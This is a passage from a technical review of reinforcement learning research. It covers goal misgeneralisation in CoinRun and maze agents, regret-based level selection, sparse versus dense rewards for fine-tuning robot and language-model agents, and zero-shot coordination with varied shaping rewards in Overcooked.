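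The new positions do not have to cover the whole level. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and they could find it anywhere in it. The maze agents were harder to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large.

Longer episodes can also provide the missing variety. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which gave no reward but destroyed monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them and learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.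 Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem because they had experienced the game without monsters.

All these remedies require the designer to vary the right feature. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels already differed in layout and obstacles, but this did not help because the coin's position never changed. Shah and colleagues point out that any training environment has many such fixed features, and that designers are unlikely to anticipate all the ones that matter.

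Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the relevant feature after training. Their proprietary algorithm compared the training data with unlabelled images from 50 new levels and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at an example of each. After another 100,000 steps of training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that trained on the average of both rewards, without human help, got it in 65.42%. Because this method fine-tunes the agent in the new levels, it does not make a frozen policy safer to use there.

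### Searching for levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated the search for useful training levels. Their method uses regret, which is how much less a policy earns in a level than the best possible policy would. For policy π in level θ, it is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return under the true reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. In the CoinRun example above, the policy that runs past the coin has a regret of 0.98. Its regret is zero if the coin is at the end. An adversary, a program that picks training levels to make the agent's regret as high as possible, would therefore keep choosing levels with the coin elsewhere until the agent learned to collect it. The adversary does not need to know what the proxy is.

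To analyse this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues divide levels by whether they can distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true return more than C below the best possible. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in which the policy will be used. The rest of the levels in both sets are non-distinguishing.

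Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in the new environment and satisfies

V(π; new) < max V(π′; new) − βC

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, its average training loss is at most 0.01. If every new level is distinguishing with C = 0.9, it loses more than 0.9 there. The theorem shows that ordinary training can accept such a policy, but not how likely training is to find one.

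The second theorem concerns training that minimises the highest regret an adversary can cause. Let Λ be any mix of levels. If

max G(π; Λ) ≤ min max G(π′; Λ) + ε

where each maximum is over Λ and the minimum is over π′, then

V(π; new) ≥ max V(π′; new) − ε

A policy that acts optimally in every level has no regret, so the minimum on the right of the first inequality is zero. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in any mix of levels, including the new one. This bound holds for every proxy and does not depend on α.

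The guarantee assumes a perfect adversary and a policy that can observe the whole level. The bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of perfect. If part of the level is hidden, some regret may be unavoidable. For instance, if two corridors look the same and only one leads to the dock, either choice the docking robot makes will be wrong in some buildings. The adversary could keep choosing those buildings, and training would then do little to reduce smaller regrets elsewhere.

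### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes, all modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training with randomly drawn levels, a form of domain randomisation, avoided goal misgeneralisation:

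| Task | Reward | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 1 per chest | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

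The researchers compared this training with two regret-based methods. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws random levels, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, its changes could move walls or the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The researchers estimated regret in two ways for each method, using either the exact best return, which a program calculated for each maze, or the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, which is easier to obtain in practice.

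In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked with 1% of distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The regret-based methods needed about twice the computing time, because they also had to test levels before training on them. Training longer with the ordinary method was less effective. In the dish task, longer training gradually overcame the proxy at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

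### Where the method still failed

If no training level was distinguishing, neither method could find one to store. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests solved this problem, even when it started with only ordinary levels. The remedy therefore depends on being able to generate distinguishing levels.

Poor estimates of regret also caused failures. In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimated best return there was probably too low. This gave the adversary low regret estimates for the levels that the agent most needed.

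The researchers placed the cheese in 122 positions in one maze and tested a policy from each set-up. Policies trained with the better methods got the cheese in more positions, but even after successful training, some policies still failed to get it in certain positions.

Choosing the levels where the agent earns the lowest return, without comparing that return with the best possible one, worked much worse. An adversary can satisfy that rule by choosing unsolvable mazes. For most training mixes in the corner task, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The resulting policies failed even in ordinary levels.

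Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, for example in a simulator, and that the reward is correct in those levels. CoinRun meets both conditions, because a program can put the coin anywhere and the coin is always worth the same. But the reward for a more complicated task may be wrong in rare situations its designer did not consider. An adversary would then measure regret against the wrong goal and could train the agent to pursue it more reliably.

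## Fine-tuning pretrained models: robot manipulation and text games

The agents in CoinRun and the mazes started with random networks. Many current robots and language-model agents start with networks that already have relevant skills, and reinforcement learning only fine-tunes those networks. This weakens the main argument for dense rewards, which is that an untrained agent may never reach the goal by chance. A pretrained policy that already succeeds in one of five attempts can learn from a reward given only for success.

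Fine-tuning can also overwrite skills that the policy learned in pretraining and would have needed in a new environment. The choice of reward may therefore affect how much of its earlier ability the policy keeps.

In robotics, the pretrained network is often a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. According to *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), developers typically start with a network pretrained on images and text, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning.

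### How much success is enough to start

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, fine-tuned a model called OpenVLA-OFT with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy makes several attempts from the same starting scene. The algorithm then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

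If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the group contains nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues discarded such groups and those in which every attempt succeeded.

The starting success rate therefore determines how often the policy can learn. On a task where the robot had to pick up two bottles, one model started with a success rate of 1.2% and another with 29.7%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 9% of the weaker model's groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure, compared with about 94% of the stronger model's. Reinforcement learning raised the weaker model's success rate to 4.3% and the stronger one's to 68.3%.

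The two models differed in how many demonstrations they had imitated. Li and colleagues made the same comparison on five simulated two-armed tasks, with these average success rates:

| Demonstrations per task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

This resembles the Reacher arm's need to reach its target by chance before it could learn, except that demonstrations instead of random actions supply the first successes. Li and colleagues put the threshold for useful learning at a starting success rate of about 5%, but only the bottle task in this comparison started between 0% and 5%. The starting rate also doesn't fully determine the gain. On a task of moving a can to a pot, the model trained on 100 demonstrations improved from 9.4% to 51.6%, a larger gain than the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations made from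 28.1%.

A model that succeeds often enough may need very few demonstrations. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, imitating one demonstration per task gave an average success rate of 48.9%. Reinforcement learning with the success reward then raised it to 96.9%, higher than the 91.0% from imitating all 50 demonstrations per task. Dense reward was unnecessary here. It might have helped the model that never succeeded, but Li and colleagues did not train any model with a dense reward.

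### A dense reward that prevented a loss

In *SA-VLA*, Pan, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward. They fine-tuned a model based on π0.5, which produces actions by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into a movement. They tested it on part of LIBERO-PLUS, a version of LIBERO that changes the camera's viewpoint and the starting arrangement of the scene.

In their sparse set-up, the policy received a reward only for success at the end. The dense set-up added a reward at every step, which depended on the phase of the task:

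| Phase | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Reach | 0.3 × reduction in the distance from gripper to object |
| Place | 0.3 × reduction in the distance from object to destination |
| Leave | 0.3 × increase in the distance from gripper to object |

The program divides each distance by a reference distance that it measures near the start of the phase. For example, if the gripper starts 40 cm from a cup and moves 4 cm closer, it earns 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If it moves back, it loses 0.03. The program infers the phase from the gripper's state and the objects' positions, so the robot can take as long as it needs on each phase. Within a phase, this reward works much like the drones' reward for progress toward a gate.

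Pan and colleagues compared the rewards in a zero-shot test and in a few-shot test, where the policy kept learning in a small sample of the perturbed scenes. In both tests, success rates rose faster and more smoothly with the dense reward. The zero-shot result is the better evidence about transfer, but they present it as learning curves and emphasise the stability of training more than the final success rate.

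Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy exploration. During training, the algorithm adds random variation to the robot's movements. When an attempt of up to 240 steps fails, a success reward doesn't show which variations helped and which did harm. The resulting updates vary greatly. Pan and colleagues argue that these updates can erase the model's knowledge of spatial relationships and make it rely on visual cues that stop working when the camera moves. A reward for each step of progress makes the updates more consistent.

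The type of noise may have exaggerated the sparse reward's problems in these curves. PPO, the learning algorithm, assumes that it knows how likely the policy was to choose each action, but the researchers added this noise from outside the policy. They acknowledge that the mismatch can make training less stable, particularly when rewards are sparse. For their final few-shot comparison, they used noise that the policy learned to control, which makes it a fairer test. These are the success rates in the perturbed scenes:

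| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5, before reinforcement learning | 81.00% |
| With added spatial features, before reinforcement learning | 83.25% |
| With spatial features, sparse reward | 77.50% |
| With spatial features, dense reward | 83.00% |
| With spatial features, dense reward and noise adapted to the scene | 83.75% |

The dense reward finished 5.5 percentage points ahead of the sparse one, but it did not improve on the starting model, which had spatial features but no reinforcement learning. Its main benefit was avoiding the loss that the sparse reward caused. Even the full method gained only half a point over the starting model, or two successes in 400 evaluation episodes. Pan and colleagues used two seeds per setting and only 100 training steps, so performance with the sparse reward might have recovered in a longer run.

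These final scores also come from policies trained in perturbed scenes, so they measure fine-tuning in the target environment. The table has no scores for ordinary LIBERO scenes after reinforcement learning, which would be needed to measure retention.

*Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that standard reinforcement learning algorithms sometimes left a robot model worse than imitation alone had. Freezing the part of the model that processes images and language prevented its performance from collapsing. Pan and colleagues also froze that part, but their sparse-reward policy still got worse. Freezing may prevent a collapse without protecting the layers that turn the network's features into movements.

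### Success rewards with new objects, scenes and tasks

Sparse rewards do not always make a pretrained robot policy less robust. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to fine-tune OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, to pick up objects and place them on a plate. The reward was sparse, though not strictly for success alone, with 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it.

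The simulated training scenes had 16 objects, 16 table designs and random object positions. The researchers compared the resulting policy with one that had imitated 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, the point at which more demonstrations stopped helping. The table gives average success rates over three seeds, with retention calculated from them:

| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Retention, imitation | Retention, reinforcement learning |
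|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table designs | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong image disturbance | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New receptacles | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Reinforcement learning had the higher success rate in every test, but its effect on retention depended on what had changed. With new tables and receptacles, both policies kept about the same share of their performance. Retention differed much more when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose or the object moved. In those tests, the policy had to act from states that the motion planner's direct paths had rarely included. Liu and colleagues found that the arm covered more of the workspace during reinforcement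 learning and learned to recover from failed grasps. This fits the idea that more varied training experience can improve transfer.

Changing the reward may do little to make a policy robust to new images. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) tested robot models with new table textures, lighting, target poses and clutter. Adding training objectives to PPO raised average success from 77.90% to 87.00% for OpenVLA and from 46.25% to 62.87% for π0.5. The PPO baselines were already trained with reinforcement learning, so these gains came from the additions to the algorithm.

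Li and colleagues tested whether training on some tasks preserves the ability to do others. They used three groups of ten LIBERO tasks, further training models on nine tasks in each group and testing them on the tenth, and repeated this with three different test tasks per group. Both imitation and reinforcement learning exceeded 90% success on the training tasks. On the test tasks, imitation often reduced success to zero, while reinforcement learning improved it in every case, by about 5 to 36.5 percentage points.

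The test tasks were probably not completely new to the model. Both methods started from a model that had imitated one demonstration per task, apparently including the tasks later used for testing. Before reinforcement learning, the model already succeeded at one test task 43.3% of the time, and training raised this to 71.8%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the success reward preserved and improved an existing skill, but weaker evidence that it taught the robot to do tasks it had never seen.

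Finally, Li and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on two real arms, with 50 attempts at each of four tasks. Average success was 17.5% after imitation and 38.5% after reinforcement learning. Simulated scores for two of the tasks help explain the improvement:

| Task and training | Simulation | Real arms | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls, imitation | 40.6% | 38% | 94% |
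| Stacking bowls, reinforcement learning | 75.8% | 70% | 92% |
| Placing a cup, imitation | 77.3% | 2% | 3% |
| Placing a cup, reinforcement learning | 94.2% | 10% | 11% |

On the bowl task, nearly all the real-world gain came from better performance in simulation, since both policies retained about the same share of their simulated performance in the real world. On the cup task, both policies did well in simulation but mostly failed in the real world. Policies trained with the same reward can therefore transfer very differently depending on the task.

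The success reward also let the policy learn methods that were not in the demonstrations. In demonstrations of the can task, the robot always grasped the can, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can into place. Both methods earned a reward of 1. A reward for grasping would have favoured the demonstrated method, which could work better in a target environment where something blocks the can's path along the table. Pushing might be more reliable on an open table. Li and colleagues did not compare how well the two methods transfer.

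None of the success-only studies trained the same model with a dense reward, so comparing their results with those of Pan and colleagues cannot show which reward is better. *Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also reports large improvements from success rewards without shaping. *SRPO* (2025) favors dense rewards and argues that success rewards waste the information in failed attempts. Both positions are plausible, because a policy can learn well from its successes and still learn faster if it also learns from its failures.

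Initial success rate alone does not explain why the sparse reward hurt one model and helped others. Pan and colleagues' model got worse after starting at 83.25%, but a model in one of Li and colleagues' experiments improved from 91.0% to 99.1% with a success reward. The experiments also differed in how the models produced actions, how the algorithms added randomness and how long training lasted, and any of these differences could explain why only one model got worse.

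### Reward per turn in text games

Language models can also act as agents. In a text game, the model reads a description of its surroundings and writes a command such as "open box". The game then describes the result, and this repeats until the model completes its quest or runs out of turns. A dense reward gives the model credit for useful commands as well as for completing the quest.

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared three levels of reward density in TextWorld, a program that generates such games. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on 3,000 episodes per level. They used PPO and RLOO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against the average of the others in its group. For example, if one of four attempts succeeds, that attempt scores 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others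 scores 0 − 1/3. PPO instead relies on its critic's estimates. These are the success rates on 100 new games of the same type:

| Reward | Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 29% | 29% |
| Sparse | 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| Dense | 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| Denser | 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward beat the sparse one with both algorithms, even though pretraining had made it possible to learn from the sparse reward and the model could already solve 29% of games before training. The intermediate reward tied with the densest for the best result with RLOO but produced no improvement with PPO. With only 100 test games, each rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so PPO's drop from 41% to 29% may be partly chance.

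Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to reward density because its estimates are unbiased. Its equal scores at the two dense levels fit this explanation, but RLOO also gained 20 points when they replaced the sparse reward with a dense one. It is safer to conclude that the most useful density depends on the algorithm, as it did for the robot arms.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) found a more consistent advantage for dense rewards. In both a game and an information-search task, PPO with a reward for each turn trained faster and more stably than PPO with a reward at the end, and performed better. On unfamiliar search tasks, a version with per-turn rewards from a language-model judge gave more correct answers than the competing methods. This is some evidence that dense rewards help when the questions change, although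 the competing methods may have differed in more than their rewards.

A per-turn reward can also help a model explore without defining its final goal. Liu, Guo and colleagues tested this in *RSPO* (2026) using ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text. An agent might have to heat an apple in a microwave and put it in the fridge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ALFWorld's usual reward as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

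The RSPO method trains a separate network to give every turn a score between −1 and 1, so that the scores for an attempt add up to roughly its final reward. It then repeats these steps:

1. Train a copy of the agent on the per-turn scores for a short time.
2. Let this copy attempt tasks, then replace its per-turn scores with the true final rewards.
3. Train the original agent on the final reward, using seven parts of its own experience to one part of the copy's.

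The replacement in the second step resembles hindsight replay, but it changes the reward instead of the goal. An inaccurate per-turn score can lead the copy to try unhelpful actions, but the main agent learns from them based only on whether they led to success. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, the method's success rate in ALFWorld was 5.7% higher than GRPO's and 8.6% higher than PPO's. The result suggests that a dense reward can help find successes even when the final policy should learn from a sparse one.

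### The starting policy and harder games

Wang and Ammanabrolu also tested how well agents transfer from easy games to harder ones, though they did not vary reward density in this experiment. The easy games had two rooms, three objects and a quest of four steps. The harder ones doubled all three numbers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on easy games, using different mixtures of correct solutions to imitate and reinforcement learning with PPO:

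| Training on easy games | Easy games | Harder games | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 episodes of reinforcement learning | 88% | 12% | 14% |
| 60 solutions | 71% | 53% | 75% |
| 60 solutions, then 400 episodes | 85% | 59% | 69% |
| 80 solutions, then 200 episodes | 95% | 35% | 37% |
| 100 solutions | 95% | 55% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning alone and the mixture with 60 solutions led to almost the same success rate on easy games, but the mixture was about five times as successful on harder ones. Imitation alone produced most of that advantage. However, 80 solutions led to worse transfer than either 60 or 100, so the exact proportions are not a reliable guide. Still, comparing two rewards could be misleading if the agents started with different policies.

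The choice of training games also mattered. An agent trained on games with eight rooms and three objects succeeded in 51% of games with eight rooms and twelve objects, matching an agent trained directly on those games. An agent trained on games with only two rooms and three objects succeeded in 27% of them.

Variety helped in ALFWorld as well. Wang and Ammanabrolu first had the model imitate 300 examples, because it could not complete any tasks without them. They then trained one agent on 1,000 tasks of picking up an object and placing it somewhere, and another on 1,000 tasks of four other types. In unseen tasks, the second agent did better even at picking and placing, succeeding 82% of the time compared with 63% for the first.

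Starting from a policy trained in the wrong environment can be worse than starting from scratch. When Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model to imitate ALFWorld solutions and then used reinforcement learning in TextWorld, its performance quickly collapsed. The same happened in the other direction, although both environments use text commands. They suggest that habits learned in one environment conflicted with the rules of the other. Similarly, the grid-world agent's habit of walking to the goal kept it from learning to fetch a key.

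## New partners in cooperative games: agents trained with different shaping rewards

A policy can fail in a familiar environment because another agent behaves in an unfamiliar way, as happened when a racing drone met an opponent from a different training run. This is harder to avoid in cooperative games, where an agent often cannot score without its partner. In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to work with a partner it never trained with, and neither trains any further. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes the common test, cross-play, in which researchers train agents separately and then pair them.

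The partner can be treated as part of the environment's dynamics. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. For the agent, the probability of reaching s′ after action a is then

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) π(b | s)

where π is the partner's policy and the sum is over the partner's actions. A new partner has a different π, so P′ changes even if the room, the rules and the reward for success stay the same.

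### Two ways to run one kitchen

The most popular test is Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it with a plate and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery typically earns both chefs 20 points. Untrained chefs rarely complete the whole sequence by chance, so researchers usually add shaping rewards. For example, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave 3 points for a good placement in the pot, 3 for picking up a plate and 5 for collecting finished soup. In most kitchens they reduced these rewards to zero over the course of training.

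Shaping can make a large difference. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing it from one training method lowered the average score with new partners from 41 to 10 in a kitchen called Coordination Ring, but hardly changed the score in the easiest kitchen.

But shaping can also affect how a team divides the work. Suppose two teams train in the same kitchen, where the first chef can get to either the onions or the plates before the second chef, and each chef receives shaping rewards only for its own actions. Team A's shaping gives 3 per onion and 1 per plate, so the first chef gets more reward by loading the three onions for each soup (9 per soup) and leaves the plates and serving to the second. Team B's gives 1 per onion and 10 per plate, so the first chef takes the plates and the second loads the onions. If both arrangements deliver soup equally fast, neither team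 has a reason to change when the shaping rewards fade to zero.

If the first chef from team A is paired with the second chef from team B, both load onions and the pot fills, but the soup is never served because neither fetches a plate. In the opposite pairing, both chefs wait with plates beside an empty pot. Both pairs score zero, although all four chefs came from successful teams. Potential-based shaping would not rule out this failure, because this kitchen has two best policies and shaping can influence which one a team learns.

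In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found that training partners produced by self-play mostly fetched onions. An agent trained with these partners never loaded an onion itself when tested with four new partners, and it scored zero with at least one of them. The training partners had different random seeds but the same rewards, so teams can become incompatible even when their shaping rewards don't differ.

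### Partners with hidden preferences

Yu and colleagues deliberately varied the partners' rewards. Earlier methods had trained a pool of partners on the game's own reward, then trained a final agent to work with all of them. This approach failed in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where onion soup and tomato soup earn the same reward but fetching tomatoes takes more walking. Every partner in one such pool made onion soup. The final agent therefore added onions to pots that a new partner had begun to fill with tomatoes, making mixed soup, which earned nothing.

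Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ records whether a certain event has just happened and each w is a randomly chosen weight. In Distant Tomato, picking up a tomato was worth 0, 10 or 20, and putting an onion in the pot was worth −10, 0 or 10. The game's own reward had a weight of 0 or 1, so some partners had no direct interest in the score. This goes further than shaping, which always keeps the task reward.

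The researchers trained 36 partners with different shaping rewards and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most. They added 18 from maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), which trains partners on the game reward with a bonus for diversity. The final agent trained with partners drawn at random from this pool.

Yu and colleagues proved that any partner that does not adapt to its teammate behaves optimally for some hidden reward. In principle, varying the reward could therefore produce every partner of this kind. But the proof allows any reward function, and the experiments used only weighted sums of at most 11 hand-picked terms.

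With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 278 in Distant Tomato, while three other methods that also used pools of 36 partners scored between 16 and 23. HSP's advantage was much smaller with partners who had less unusual preferences. In two of three onion-only kitchens, HSP did no better than MEP when paired with models trained to imitate people.

Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, 12 in each of five kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots, teams with the HSP agent averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for teams with the other agents. The HSP agent collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the other agents rarely used. HSP also did better than the other methods in Counter Circuit, the hardest onion-only kitchen, but about the same in the two simpler ones.

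### Ten shapings and a vote

Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, kept the delivery reward and varied only the shaping:

R = (delivery reward) + w₁f₁ + … + w₆f₆

Three of the features f reward events: putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a plate and picking up soup. The other three reward being close to the plate dispenser, a pot or the soup. Each weight is between 0 and 10, so a shaping is a list of six numbers, such as (10, 8, 2, 3, 5, 0). The researchers compared four ways of choosing ten shapings:

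| Method | How it chooses the weights |
|---|---|
| Random | Draws every weight at random |
| Stratified grid | Divides each weight's range into ten equal parts and uses each part once |
| Surrogate network | Learns from 41 earlier results to predict the delivery reward from the six weights, then keeps the best of 1,000 random candidates |
| Language model | Gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 41 results and the game's code, and asks for varied shapings that should perform well |

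For each shaping reward, they trained a population with TrajeDi, a method that encourages agents to behave differently and trains one extra agent to work well with all of them. The ten extra agents then formed an ensemble, voting at each step and taking the most popular action. Each voter had practised only with agents that shared its shaping reward, so the rewards varied among the voters, whereas in HSP they vary among the training partners.

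The test partners were separately trained agents with random shapings that the ensemble had not encountered. They had learned with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In the Random3 kitchen, both chefs can move around the same area. The other two kitchens separate them and give them different resources, so they depend more on each other. These are the average delivery rewards:

| Agent | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
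|---|---|---|---|
| Single TrajeDi agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| HSP | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ten voters, all with the same shaping | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voters, random shapings | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voters, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ten voters, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voters, surrogate network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

Powell and colleagues report that the two best selection methods improved on ten voters trained with the same shaping reward by 62% to 119%. This is the right baseline because voting alone raised the score by 59% to 227% over a single agent. One likely reason voting helps is that the other voters can overrule an agent that acts strangely in an unfamiliar situation. The low HSP scores are less informative because HSP used one agent and was compared with ensembles of ten.

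The remaining improvement could come from better shaping as well as more varied shaping. The shapings selected using the surrogate network were the least varied of the four sets, with average weights of 9.5 to 9.7 out of 10 for all three event rewards, yet they produced the highest score in two kitchens. They were selected for high predicted delivery reward, so they may have trained better cooks. The study did not test this by training ten voters with one of the best of these shapings. Random shapings give somewhat cleaner evidence for variety because they were not selected for performance. They still beat the shared shaping by 27% to 51%, although that shared shaping may have been worse than a typical random one.

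The choice of test partners may also have favoured the method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, warn that test partners can resemble training partners too closely if researchers generate both in the same way. Here, both groups of partners had varied shaping rewards, though they learned with different algorithms. Powell and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

### Whether the variety has to come from rewards

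These experiments suggest that the bias shaping can introduce could be used to create partners with different habits. A shaping reward that makes one team always load onions from the same side is a problem if that team later gets a new partner, but a population trained with many such biases can include habits that no single reward would have produced. Other researchers already create partners this way. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes 24 agents trained with rewards that encourage or discourage particular behaviours, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adds preference terms to a sparse reward to train test partners.

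Other sources of variety might work just as well, and neither main study fully tests this. Powell and colleagues' baseline already had some variety from TrajeDi and from separate training runs, so their result suggests that varied shaping can add to it. They did not compare varied shaping with other changes, such as varied starting positions. Yu and colleagues came closer to a full test by comparing pools of equal size with different kinds of variety. Their tomato result is good evidence that varied rewards can supply habits that the other methods miss. But performance in Counter Circuit got worse when they replaced the MEP half of the pool with more preference-trained partners, so varied rewards did not fully replace the variety from MEP.

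Later comparisons are mixed. Wang, Chuang and colleagues found that HSP averaged 56 points over five kitchens and MEP 42, but their test partners had hidden preferences much like those in HSP's training pool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used preference-trained test partners, in a simplified football game, and found almost no difference between HSP and three methods with other kinds of variety. Measured as a fraction of the score of an agent trained specifically for each partner, HSP scored 0.80, the other three methods 0.78 to 0.81, and plain self-play 0.20.

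In the PopGen experiments, Teiletche and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of different playing styles, then turned each description either into a program meant to play that way or into a reward function for training an agent. The programs followed their descriptions in 66% of checks on average, and the reward-trained agents in 43%. Agents that practised with the programs also scored higher with new partners in all four games. Useful training partners can therefore be produced without varying rewards, and varying rewards may be an unreliable way to produce a partner with a particular style.

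The same study tested the effect of partner variety separately from the number of partners. Every training pool had eight partners, but some contained copies. With one or two distinct behaviours in the pool, every trained agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39.

In some kitchens, an agent may not need varied partners at all. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play, then trained another ten that started many episodes from situations recorded when different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with itself, and the reward did not vary. The table shows average scores with an agent's usual partner and with new ones, with retention calculated from them:

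| Kitchen | Training starts | Usual partner | New partners | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Standard | 214 | 96 | 45% |
| Coordination Ring | Varied | 269 | 198 | 74% |
| Forced Coordination | Standard | 199 | 138 | 69% |
| Forced Coordination | Varied | 200 | 193 | 97% |
| Counter Circuit | Standard | 163 | 59 | 36% |
| Counter Circuit | Varied | 184 | 140 | 76% |

Much of the failure with new partners therefore came from unfamiliar situations, even when the agents' habits were compatible. Training with a pool of partners with varied shaping would also expose an agent to more situations, which could explain part of the pool's benefit. Varied starts would probably not be enough in Distant Tomato, where an agent must notice which soup its partner is making. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens with hidden information and found that the wider experience from varied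 starts did not solve them.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with varied partners in computer-generated kitchens, which added variety much as random coin positions did in CoinRun. The partners differed in random seed and amount of training but shared the same reward. When 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens, the agent trained this way had the highest average score, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. HSP was not among the six, so the test does not show whether partners with varied rewards would have improved the result.

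## Carrying the reward to a new environment and training again

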